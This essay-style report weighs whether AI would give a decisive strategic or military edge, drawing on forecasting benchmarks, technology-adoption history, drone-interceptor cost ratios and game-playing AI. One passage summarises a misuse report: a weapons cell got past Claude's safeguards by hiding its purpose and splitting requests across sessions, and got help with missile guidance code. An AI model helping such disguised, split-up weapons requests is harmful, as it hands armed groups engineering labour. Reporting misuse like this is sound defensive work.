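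The gap shrinks at the very top. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same army tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. They could separate out the heads of companies with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion) in assets, who score close to doctors on the army's scale from 1 to 9:

| Group | Figures in Barak and Edelman's essay | Adams and colleagues |
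|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Lawyers | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Heads of the largest companies | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Heads of the smallest companies | 5.8 | 6.0 |

Scores rise steadily with company size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence matters less as decisions become larger and longer-range, although larger companies can also choose from more candidates.

Companies also choose leaders for traits other than reasoning ability. Army psychologists interviewed each conscript and rated traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and this rating predicted who became a chief executive about twice as strongly as the reasoning test did. A company that selects for several traits at once will usually end up with someone who isn't extreme on any one of them, even if all of them help. Adams and colleagues estimate that an extra centimetre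 of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points, but few people would conclude that height improves an executive's foresight. The data don't measure how well people do the job once they have it, which is what the argument depends on.

Barak and Edelman answer that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would be unlikely to keep passing over cleverer candidates if those candidates did better. Adams and colleagues give this some support, using traits measured by the army. They find that male managers who had better combinations of traits than the median head of a large company, but never got such a job, outnumber the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. Boards therefore seem to be paying mainly for something other than those traits.

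A larger difficulty is that all these comparisons are between people. The army's top score covers only the best 4 per cent, and an AI might differ from the best human planner by much more than a doctor differs from a mayor.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Barak and Edelman argue, more fundamentally, that the future gets harder to predict the further away it is, until greater capability stops helping. For example, an elaborate weather model is far more accurate than a simple one a few days ahead, but further out neither does better than the average for the time of year.

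The mathematics of chaotic systems gives a formula for this:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in what the forecaster knows about the present, Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and T is how long the forecast stays useful. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day, and the starting error is a hundredth of the largest tolerable one. The forecast then stays useful for about 13 days. Measuring the present 1,000 times more precisely adds only about 20 days, because the error reaches the limit after about ten more doublings. To see a whole year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10<sup>53</sup> times more precise than the original ones.

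This argument is strong if wars and politics behave like weather, but nobody knows how fast errors double in them. Barak and Edelman say they don't mean that real societies meet the formal definition of chaos. If errors doubled every 60 days, the same thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by about 600 days, and a planner who could see that much further ahead than the enemy would have an enormous advantage.

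A little evidence suggests that forecasting errors grow more slowly in politics than in weather. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues about superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell what would and wouldn't happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That 240-day advantage would require starting information about 16 times better if errors doubled every 60 days, and impossibly precise information if they doubled every two days. Both doubling times are hypothetical. Skill extended the superforecasters' range by months, which it can't do for weather forecasters, though tournament questions may favour slow-moving events.

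The formula also applies only to predicting the exact course of events. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they can tell that the month will be warmer than January. Similarly, a planner who can't predict the course of any one battle may predict quite well which side will run out of shells.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments directly test how well AI can predict events, because everyone has to commit to a probability beforehand. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, where lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.09 on that question, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent.

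In 2025 AI still forecast less accurately than human experts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared leading language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the site's crowd on Brier scores but did significantly worse than a group of experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots lost by about 18 points a question in the first quarter of 2025 and by 20 in the second. They lost by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, and chance could easily produce the summer gap. The four best individual forecasters that summer were people.

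Other tests point the same way. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The results look different at different distances:

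| How far ahead | How AI compares with the best people |
|---|---|
| About ten days, on series of data such as share prices | 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters in early results (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Fifty days or more, on a mix of data and news events | Several AI systems about level with superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Up to four months, on news events | An AI won the Metaculus Cup, though its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best (Hindustan Times) |
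| Several years | No rigorous test yet; a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic thinks people keep an edge (Hindustan Times) |

There are therefore no results for the long horizons that matter most to Barak and Edelman's argument. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark's questions with known answers lean towards short horizons and plentiful data, while many longer ones are still pending. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that doesn't change. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts the second point and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026.

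Tetlock Among the Machines argues that AI is now close to matching the best human forecasters. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with them. He credits the improvement more to speed and thoroughness than to judgment. In half an hour an AI can do research that would take him a week, and for one question an AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Barak and Edelman expected AI to have this kind of advantage, in processing a lot of information over fairly short time horizons. The advantage also seems cheap to copy. The man whose bot won the Metaculus Cup spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

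It is disputed whether AI will become much better than people at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* sets out Daniel Reeves's case for a ceiling, based on a 2010 study. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film takings. The blog's author still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will break through, partly because sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out teams and keep matches unpredictable. War may have some of the same bias. Governments seldom fight when both sides can see who will win, so the wars that do happen are probably harder to predict than the ones that don't.

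ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), found that by August none of the 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had reliably improved on that price, and 442 had done worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. A tie between AI and trained people is consistent with their prediction, but the trend since then doesn't favor it.

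Military planners mostly need answers to conditional questions, which are harder, such as whether the enemy will move its reserves if friendly forces cross at the northern bridge. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought it had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

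### Winning without foresight

A planner can also win without seeing far ahead. A sailor can cross an ocean by checking the position and correcting the course, without predicting every gust. If a headquarters' errors double every two days and it gets fresh information every morning, they grow by only about 40 per cent between corrections. The headquarters can also delay committing, for instance by holding bridging equipment near two crossings until it sees which one the enemy has left weak. An AI that reads reports faster would let an army correct more often, and this is the kind of short-term skill Barak and Edelman think AI will have.

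Weisiger argues that opponents in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even the most capable machine would on average win a third of its games, lose a third and draw a third against an opponent who chooses at random. His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and if French and British generals had seen through the deception sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an advanced AI might have found the best available plan, but that plan would still have carried a serious risk of failure.

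Rock-paper-scissors overstates the case a little, because real generals are bad at choosing randomly and the options in war are rarely equally good. A small edge might survive, and small edges add up. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round wins a best-of-five match 59 per cent of the time, a best-of-101 match about 84 per cent of the time, and a best-of-1,001 match almost always.

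This works only if the rounds are independent, so it helps a trading firm with thousands of separate bets more than a state that fights few wars. The thousands of small engagements within each war help the side with the edge less than their number suggests, because they share supply lines, weather and a commander. If an army's units also rely on copies of one AI model, they share its blind spots too, and a hundred engagements may amount to only a handful of independent rounds.

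Even a long run of military victories may not get a government what it wanted. Weisiger points out that a lack of military strength was not why the United States failed to install its preferred governments in Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects AI propaganda to make such goals harder to achieve, because people who suspect that a message came from the enemy's AI will resist it more stubbornly.

### What electricity did for armies

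The second argument, about organisations, starts from how slowly earlier technologies changed war. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, spreads into a wide range of activities and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. They use electricity as their model. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts and belts saved very little energy. The big gains came after they redesigned their plants to give each machine its own motor.

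Armed forces also adopted electricity gradually. Engineers had the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, more than forty years after the dynamo, and its military uses kept multiplying between the wars, including radio for coordinating fleets, searchlights against night attacks, electric drive for submarines and electrical systems for aiming guns. None of these alone would have decided a war. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could make more of every other weapon. Ding and Dafoe think scholars who concentrate on autonomous weapons overlook the same effect in AI.

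Ding and Dafoe also argue that a military needs a broad industrial base to benefit from a technology like electricity. The Russian military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but Russia had too few electrical engineers, factories and power stations to build on its lead. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check that Russia wasn't just bad at adopting new weapons, they compare this with its record on submarines, a narrower technology that didn't depend on electrifying the whole economy.

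Ding and Dafoe expect profound but slow effects, so their work only partly supports people who expect small gains. They also reject a common view that civilian technologies spread so easily that weaker armies soon catch up. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's timetable is wrong by decades, but over those decades a country with plenty of AI engineers and computing power could build a lead that a poorer rival would find very hard to close.

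### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related case about the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, like electricity or the internet, that may transform society but will do so over decades and under human control. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as a better way to train language models, from the products that companies build with it and from the changes people then make to how they work. However much laboratories speed up invention, those changes happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws can adapt.

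Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that American hospitals bought to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its maker tested it, but in use it missed about two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a great many false alarms. Hospitals are right to be slow to adopt new tools after an experience like that. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution will hold wherever mistakes can kill people. That would seem to include armies, but they leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Unlike a hospital, an army that adopts a tool too slowly may face an enemy that already has it.

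### Judgment and data in war

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe AI as a way of making prediction easier, where prediction means using known information to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs good data and somebody's judgment about what matters. A model might give a 95 per cent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough when the vehicle might be a school bus. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as prediction becomes easier, armies will use it more, and data and judgment will become more valuable.

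So they expect AI to do best at supply, maintenance and staffing, where records are plentiful and people agree about the aim. They expect it to do worst at strategy and command, where each war is different, the enemy hides its actions and a country's own leaders may disagree about the aim. An enemy will also attack whatever the AI depends on, by feeding it false data or confusing the people who decide. They conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

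In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) reach a similar view of the data four years later. They credit AI's skill at writing code partly to plentiful examples and easy checking. War has neither, and they call the lack of good data there "a fundamental limitation". They also describe how projects fail after the model works. In armed forces, one unit typically runs the computers, another builds the models and a third uses them in operations, and a good model may never get from the unit that built it to the unit that would use it.

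Their best example of success is much older than AI. In the Second World War, British controllers used the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course towards a German bomber. When they knew the bomber's height, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent and saved several minutes each time. It worked because Britain had built radar stations, reporting lines and control rooms around it.

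Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between machine prediction and human judgment fits an image classifier better than it fits a language model, which can discuss a campaign's aims as well as estimate its odds of success. An AI might now do some of the work they assigned to human judgment. But it can't decide what a government wants, and false reports will mislead it however well it reasons.

### How fast adoption has been

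People have taken up AI much faster than electricity, but they still use it for only a small share of their work. An electric factory needed new wiring, motors and often a new building, while most AI reaches people through computers they already own. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of working-age American adults were using generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45 per cent a year before. ChatGPT had appeared less than three years earlier, and personal computers and the internet had both spread more slowly at the same stage. But they also estimated that workers were using generative AI for only about 6 per cent of their working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor, discussing earlier figures, had already argued that reorganising work around a tool takes much longer than trying it.

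Forecasting shows how fast a small market can change when the product is cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI firm FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Start-ups are already selling AI forecasts to hedge funds and governments. A hedge fund can test a new model on its own records and start using it without asking anyone's permission, and a lone hacker has even less to reorganise. Before an army can use a new system, it has to buy it, train thousands of people on it, make it comply with the law and fit the chain of command, and trust it with lives.

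Armies adapt faster in war than in peace. Grossman and Goldman describe how Ukraine dealt with Russian jamming, which cut the radio link between drones and their operators. The operator now picks the target while the drone is still outside the jammers' range, and onboard software locks onto that part of the camera image and steers the drone the rest of the way. Expensive weapons had used this technique since the 1970s. The American start-up Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Vyriy Drone put it into mass-produced drones at a time when Ukraine had strong reasons not to wait for a perfect version. Weisiger notes that countermeasures usually follow. As drones have become more important in Ukraine, both sides have spent more on stopping them, with better jammers and with simple netting.

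## The case that AI helps the weaker side

People who think AI helps the weaker side believe it mainly supplies expert labour, which weaker actors are short of. Ukraine is by far the poorer side in its war with Russia, and they see its drones as a sign of where AI is heading.

AI can narrow the gap between two sides if it adds labour instead of multiplying what each side already has. Suppose one army has 1,000 weapons engineers and its opponent has five, a ratio of 200 to 1. If AI makes every engineer 20 times as productive, the ratio stays the same. If AI instead gives each side the equivalent of 100 extra engineers, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. The larger army can afford more AI, but even if it buys 100 times as much as its opponent, the ratio rises only to about 105 to 1. This arithmetic leaves out steel, explosives and soldiers, which AI doesn't supply.

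### Scharre's argument

In *Losing the War of the Future*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Paul Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that drones and AI are ending America's technological lead in war. His main example is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In 39 days, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

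Earlier American leads in stealth aircraft and guided weapons depended on technology that opponents couldn't easily get. But small drones use parts from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. Companies sell AI around the world, and Chinese models trail American ones by only months. American planners used large language models to rank targets in Iran, and Scharre expects "every military and nonstate group on the planet" to have similar tools.

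Like Danzig, he thinks adopting a tool matters more than inventing it. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Britain built the first aircraft carriers but had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

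By this argument, AI helps whoever adapts fastest, which may or may not be the weaker side. Scharre thinks the United States can stay ahead if it changes quickly. He also wants it to keep advanced chips from China, because he thinks computing power will matter to a country's strength as factories did in the industrial age. If he is right about computing power, rich countries should benefit from AI even when everyone has the same models.

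Some military AI needs little computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine runs models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end chips. A small state without enough chips to run thousands of AI planners might therefore still be able to build a drone that steers itself.

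### How a weaker side could gain

The argument starts with AI reducing the skill needed for an attack. Writing software that guides a drone to a moving target used to require scarce engineers, and finding a person from scraps of online information used to require trained analysts. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of whether AI could match social media accounts belonging to the same person. A typical case had about 37,000 words of posts, which an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were artificial, so the test is better evidence of speed than of accuracy on real people.

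The weapons also cost less, so a poor actor can afford to lose most of them, while rich opponents own a small number of very expensive ships and aircraft. Iranian missiles destroyed a $300 million American E-3 early-warning aircraft, leaving 15 in the fleet. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in the first two years of the war, using drone boats and anti-ship missiles. Scharre puts the price of a drone boat at about $300,000.

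Finally, the weaker side often has more to lose, so it tries harder. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000, although the American economy is 140 times larger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the American military will struggle to adopt AI quickly without a threat to the country's existence, and that a total war with China would remove most of the barriers to adoption. If so, part of the weaker side's advantage lasts only while the stronger side doesn't feel threatened enough to adopt AI quickly.

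Much of this evidence concerns cheap drones more than AI. Iranian crews program the Shahed, Iran's best-known attack drone, with a destination before launch, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US*. Scharre says most drones today have a remote pilot or follow simple instructions, and he expects AI to change this by letting them search for their own targets and coordinate in swarms. The Iran war is therefore only indirect evidence for his claims about AI.

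### The price of a drone and the price of stopping it

A cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to destroy a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a price of $35,000 for a Shahed drone in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. The newest Patriot missile, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Using one missile per drone gives a ratio of about 111 to 1, but Oman Observer reports that military protocol calls for at least two missiles per target. Ukraine’s small interceptor drones cost much less, according to Military Times’ *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026).

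| What the defender fires | Price | Cost for each $1 the attacker spent on a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Two PAC-3 MSE missiles | $7.8 million | $223 |
| One PAC-3 MSE missile (Small Wars Journal) | $3.9 million | $111 |
| One NASAMS missile (CSIS) | Just over $1 million | About $30 |
| One American Coyote interceptor (Scharre) | $125,000 | $3.57 |
| One Merops interceptor (Scharre) | $15,000 | $0.43 |
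| One Ukrainian interceptor drone (Military Times) | $3,000 to $5,000 | $0.09 to $0.14 |

These ratios don't account for misses. Military Times gives Ukraine's interceptor drones a success rate of over 60 per cent, or at most about $8,300 per drone destroyed. But it also reports that they flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, roughly one for every four flights. If every flight used up an interceptor, each success cost between $13,000 and $21,000. That is still cheaper than a $35,000 Shahed, but not cheaper than the foam-and-plywood decoys that make up about a third of Russia's mass attacks. Scharre also mentions recent estimates of $7,000 for a Shahed, and at that price Ukraine could again be spending more to destroy each one than it costs Russia.

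The attacker also pays for weapons that miss. CSIS found that fewer than one in ten Shahed drones hit their targets, so Russia spent about $350,000 per target struck, compared with around $1 million for its most cost-effective missile.

Some defence writers think it is wrong to compare the price of an interceptor with the price of the drone it shoots down. In Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, the air defence officer Peter Mitchell argues that the interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents. By that reasoning, firing a $3.9 million missile to protect a $300 million aircraft makes sense if the incoming drone has more than a 1.3 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft. *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, a paper from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre on air power, makes the same point about the Red Sea, where Western navies spent between 2 and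 100 times as much per engagement as the Houthi movement in Yemen.

Mitchell's comparison can help a commander decide whether to fire, but it doesn't show how long the missiles will last. The CSIS analysis, which used data up to December 2024, put US production at 48 PAC-3 Patriot missiles a month. Russia launched 6,462 Shahed-type drones in March 2026, according to Siegel, in *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations & Cost Efficiencies*. Nobody could get enough Patriots to shoot down that many drones, whatever the budget, and defenders mostly don't try. Siegel quotes a defence company executive who writes that Patriot against Shahed "is not really how the engagement is being fought". Ukraine also uses machine guns and sends drones off course with false navigation signals. Even so, Scharre reports that the United States used up about half of its Patriot missiles in the Iran war.

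A weaker side can also run out of money first. *Burn Rate*, a report by the Washington think tank JINSA, estimates that Iran's missile strikes in the war of June 2025 cost it between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion, while American and Israeli interceptors cost about $1.5 billion. Iran's economy is much smaller, so the same expense hurts it more. This comparison may differ so much from the one with Shaheds because ballistic missiles cost far more than drones.

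### Small weapons teams with commercial AI

The most direct evidence about AI itself comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes six cases in which people used Claude, the company's AI model, to work on conventional weapons or on related intelligence and purchasing.

One was a cell in northern Yemen with three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, so that one wrote guidance code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions, and some requests got through.

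The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members went back to Claude to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into use. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation software that works offline without Claude.

In another case, a small team of Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could choose their own targets, including people. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic's report also describes an Iran-linked user who compiled guides to American naval forces in the region from public photographs, ship transponders and satellite image searches.

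Anthropic says the people in its weapons-building cases already had the necessary expertise and hardware. Claude reduced the time and number of software engineers they needed, but it didn't turn amateurs into missile designers. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about hacking, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals.

The six cases also don't clearly support the idea that AI helps the weaker side. Three were in China and two in Russia. One of the Chinese users, whom Anthropic linked to military research institutions, built software for jamming and suppressing air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, the weaker side in that contest. Anthropic can see only its own customers and chose its most notable cases, so the count is weak evidence of how many small groups are doing the same with open-weight models on their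 own computers.

### What the stronger side gains

Cheap weapons help whichever side can build the most of them. The Shahed helped Iran against a much stronger opponent, but in Ukraine the stronger side uses it. UNIAN's *Шахед*, a Ukrainian news article whose title means "Shahed", reports that Russia launched 8,150 long-range drones in May 2026 and that Ukraine shot down 92 per cent. The failure rate was similar between September 2022 and December 2024, when about 90 per cent of drones failed to reach their targets, according to CSIS data. But an average of roughly 54 a month got through in that period, while about 670 escaped being shot down in May 2026, though some of those would have been decoys or strays.

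Strong countries can also buy the weaker side's inventions. In the first weeks of the Iran war, the Pentagon and at least one Gulf government were in talks to buy Ukrainian interceptors, according to a Financial Times report cited in Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*. One manufacturer said it could make them for as little as $1,400 each. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion for 340,000 cheap drones by 2027. In July the US Army gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot interceptors, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). At $3.9 million each, the full amount would pay for about 15,000.

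But money doesn't produce weapons quickly. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* supports the US defence secretary's estimate that replacing the missiles will take "months and years". An earlier American programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems but produced hundreds. The Carnegie Endowment says that mass-producing autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese parts, and that these substitutes don't yet exist.

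Cheap weapons may not stay cheap either. Russia's new jet-powered drones are harder to stop but lack the low price that made the older ones attractive, and defending against them will also cost Ukraine more, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). If each side has to keep paying for better drones and interceptors, the richer side can do so for longer.

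The stronger side may also get the best AI first, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this matters most when the task is hard. The company asked several models to write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, with 12 practice flights each time. Its own Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80 per cent of flights, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit it on 15 per cent. Across all settings, including camouflage and evasive driving, the rates were 20 per cent and 1.6 per cent. On the easier task of dropping a payload onto a stationary target, Kimi K3 came within five metres on 83 per cent of flights, and Opus 5 almost never missed.

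An enemy that hides, dodges and jams signals makes the job harder, which should favour whoever has the better model. Anthropic thinks people working with these models would do better than the models did alone, and expects open-weight models to catch up eventually.

The airpower analyst Justin Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that small drones have been so effective in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air, and both armies have had to fight slowly over fixed lines. Drones might not work as well against a country that can win control of the air. The Iran war is partial evidence against this, since Iran still hit American bases while American aircraft dominated the sky. But Iran used long-range missiles and drones, which are harder for poor groups to make than quadcopters.

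### What would tell the three views apart

The Iran war fits all three positions. Someone who expects a decisive lead can say that America's lead in AI was too small to be decisive. A sceptic can say that AI helped choose thousands of targets but did not win the war. Scharre's side can point to the aircraft and interceptors that the United States lost to Iran's cheaper weapons.

A better test would compare what one task, such as getting a drone past a defended border, costs a rich actor and a poor one before and after an AI capability becomes widely available. If AI helps the weaker side, the poor actor's cost should fall by a larger percentage and stay down after the rich actor has had time to buy the same tools. If a lead in AI is decisive, the leader's cost should fall much further than anyone else's, and the gap should widen with each new generation of models. If the gains from AI are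 limited, neither cost should change much, except for work that software can finish on its own.

If a group with no engineers used AI to build a working guided weapon, that would be especially strong evidence for the third position. The Yemen cell is the closest case so far, but its members already had expertise.

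## Whether skill at strategy games carries over

Programs can now beat the best human players at chess, Go, poker and Stratego, a board game that resembles a war between armies of hidden pieces. Whether the same skill would let AI out-think generals and traders depends on which parts of it carry over to war and markets.

A training method carries over if using it to train a program from scratch produces a champion at a new game. Transfer means that an already trained program can handle a new task. Training methods for game programs have carried over much more successfully than the trained programs have transferred.

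*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, an algorithm from the AI company DeepMind. With almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), it beat a world-champion program at each. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random moves, so the copy that had mastered chess had not learned to play Go.

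### How a program learns to win

AlphaZero combines a neural network, a search and self-play. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, an estimate of the final result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search plays out possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have seldom been tried. In self-play, the program plays both sides, choosing every move by search, and then adjusts the network based on the result.

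The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game, v is the network's estimate of that result, p is the network's move probabilities and π is how often the search chose each move. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the program went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training pushes the network to give similar positions higher values. The second term pushes p towards π, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 800 simulated continuations to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds even better moves.

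AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice to learn chess, playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero won by choosing better which ones to examine.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules but no advice about good play. The program could therefore work out exactly where any move would lead, take moves back, and score every finished game without dispute. Generals and fund managers cannot reliably do any of these things.

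### Hidden cards and hidden armies

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position, which makes these games poor models of war. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why ordinary search fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. All three of its own options then look equally good, so it might play rock every time, and an opponent who notices will play paper every time. A player in such a game has to think about how often to make each choice, because an opponent can spot a habit and exploit it.

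Their poker program, Pluribus, learned how often to make each choice by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After a practice hand, the program calculates what its other options would have earned. If it folded and lost $100 when calling would have won $300, it adds 400 to its "regret" about not calling. In later hands, it chooses options with more regret more often. It can calculate what the other options would have earned only because it plays every seat in practice and so has access to every player's strategy.

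Pluribus learned its basic strategy in eight days on one server, for about $144. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, it won overall in 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who played it five at a time and had each won more than $1 million at poker.

Six-player poker also lacks a guarantee that simpler games have. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a strategy called a Nash equilibrium won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players, this guarantee disappears. Brown and Sandholm imagine lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, so sellers who choose independently will probably end up unevenly spaced. Markets have thousands of participants, and wars have allies, neutrals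 and outcomes that hurt both sides, so neither offers this guarantee. Still, Pluribus's wins at six-player poker show that a program can sometimes succeed without it.

Real-time war games were harder to learn by self-play alone. In StarCraft II, players build economies and armies and see only what their own units can see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that a program that fights well on the ground will do worse at first if it experiments clumsily with aircraft, so it may never discover how to use them. Their program, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating records of human games, which put it above 84 per cent of players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of almost 900 versions of itself, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. It finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked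 human players, even though the researchers had limited how fast it could act.

Diplomacy comes closer to statecraft, because its seven players negotiate in private before they all move at once. In 2022, Meta entered its program Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages a game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average.

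A later test undercuts Cicero's results as evidence that AI can negotiate its way to victory. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so it was winning through its choice of moves. The best human players win by mastering communication as well. Cicero is therefore weak support for Kokotajlo's picture of conquest as a process of recruiting allies.

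Stratego took AI the longest to master. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in two-player Texas hold'em. A research effort costing millions of dollars had failed to reach the level of the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Ataraxos that reached that level. It cost a few thousand dollars to train and used about one five-hundredth of the earlier effort's computing budget.

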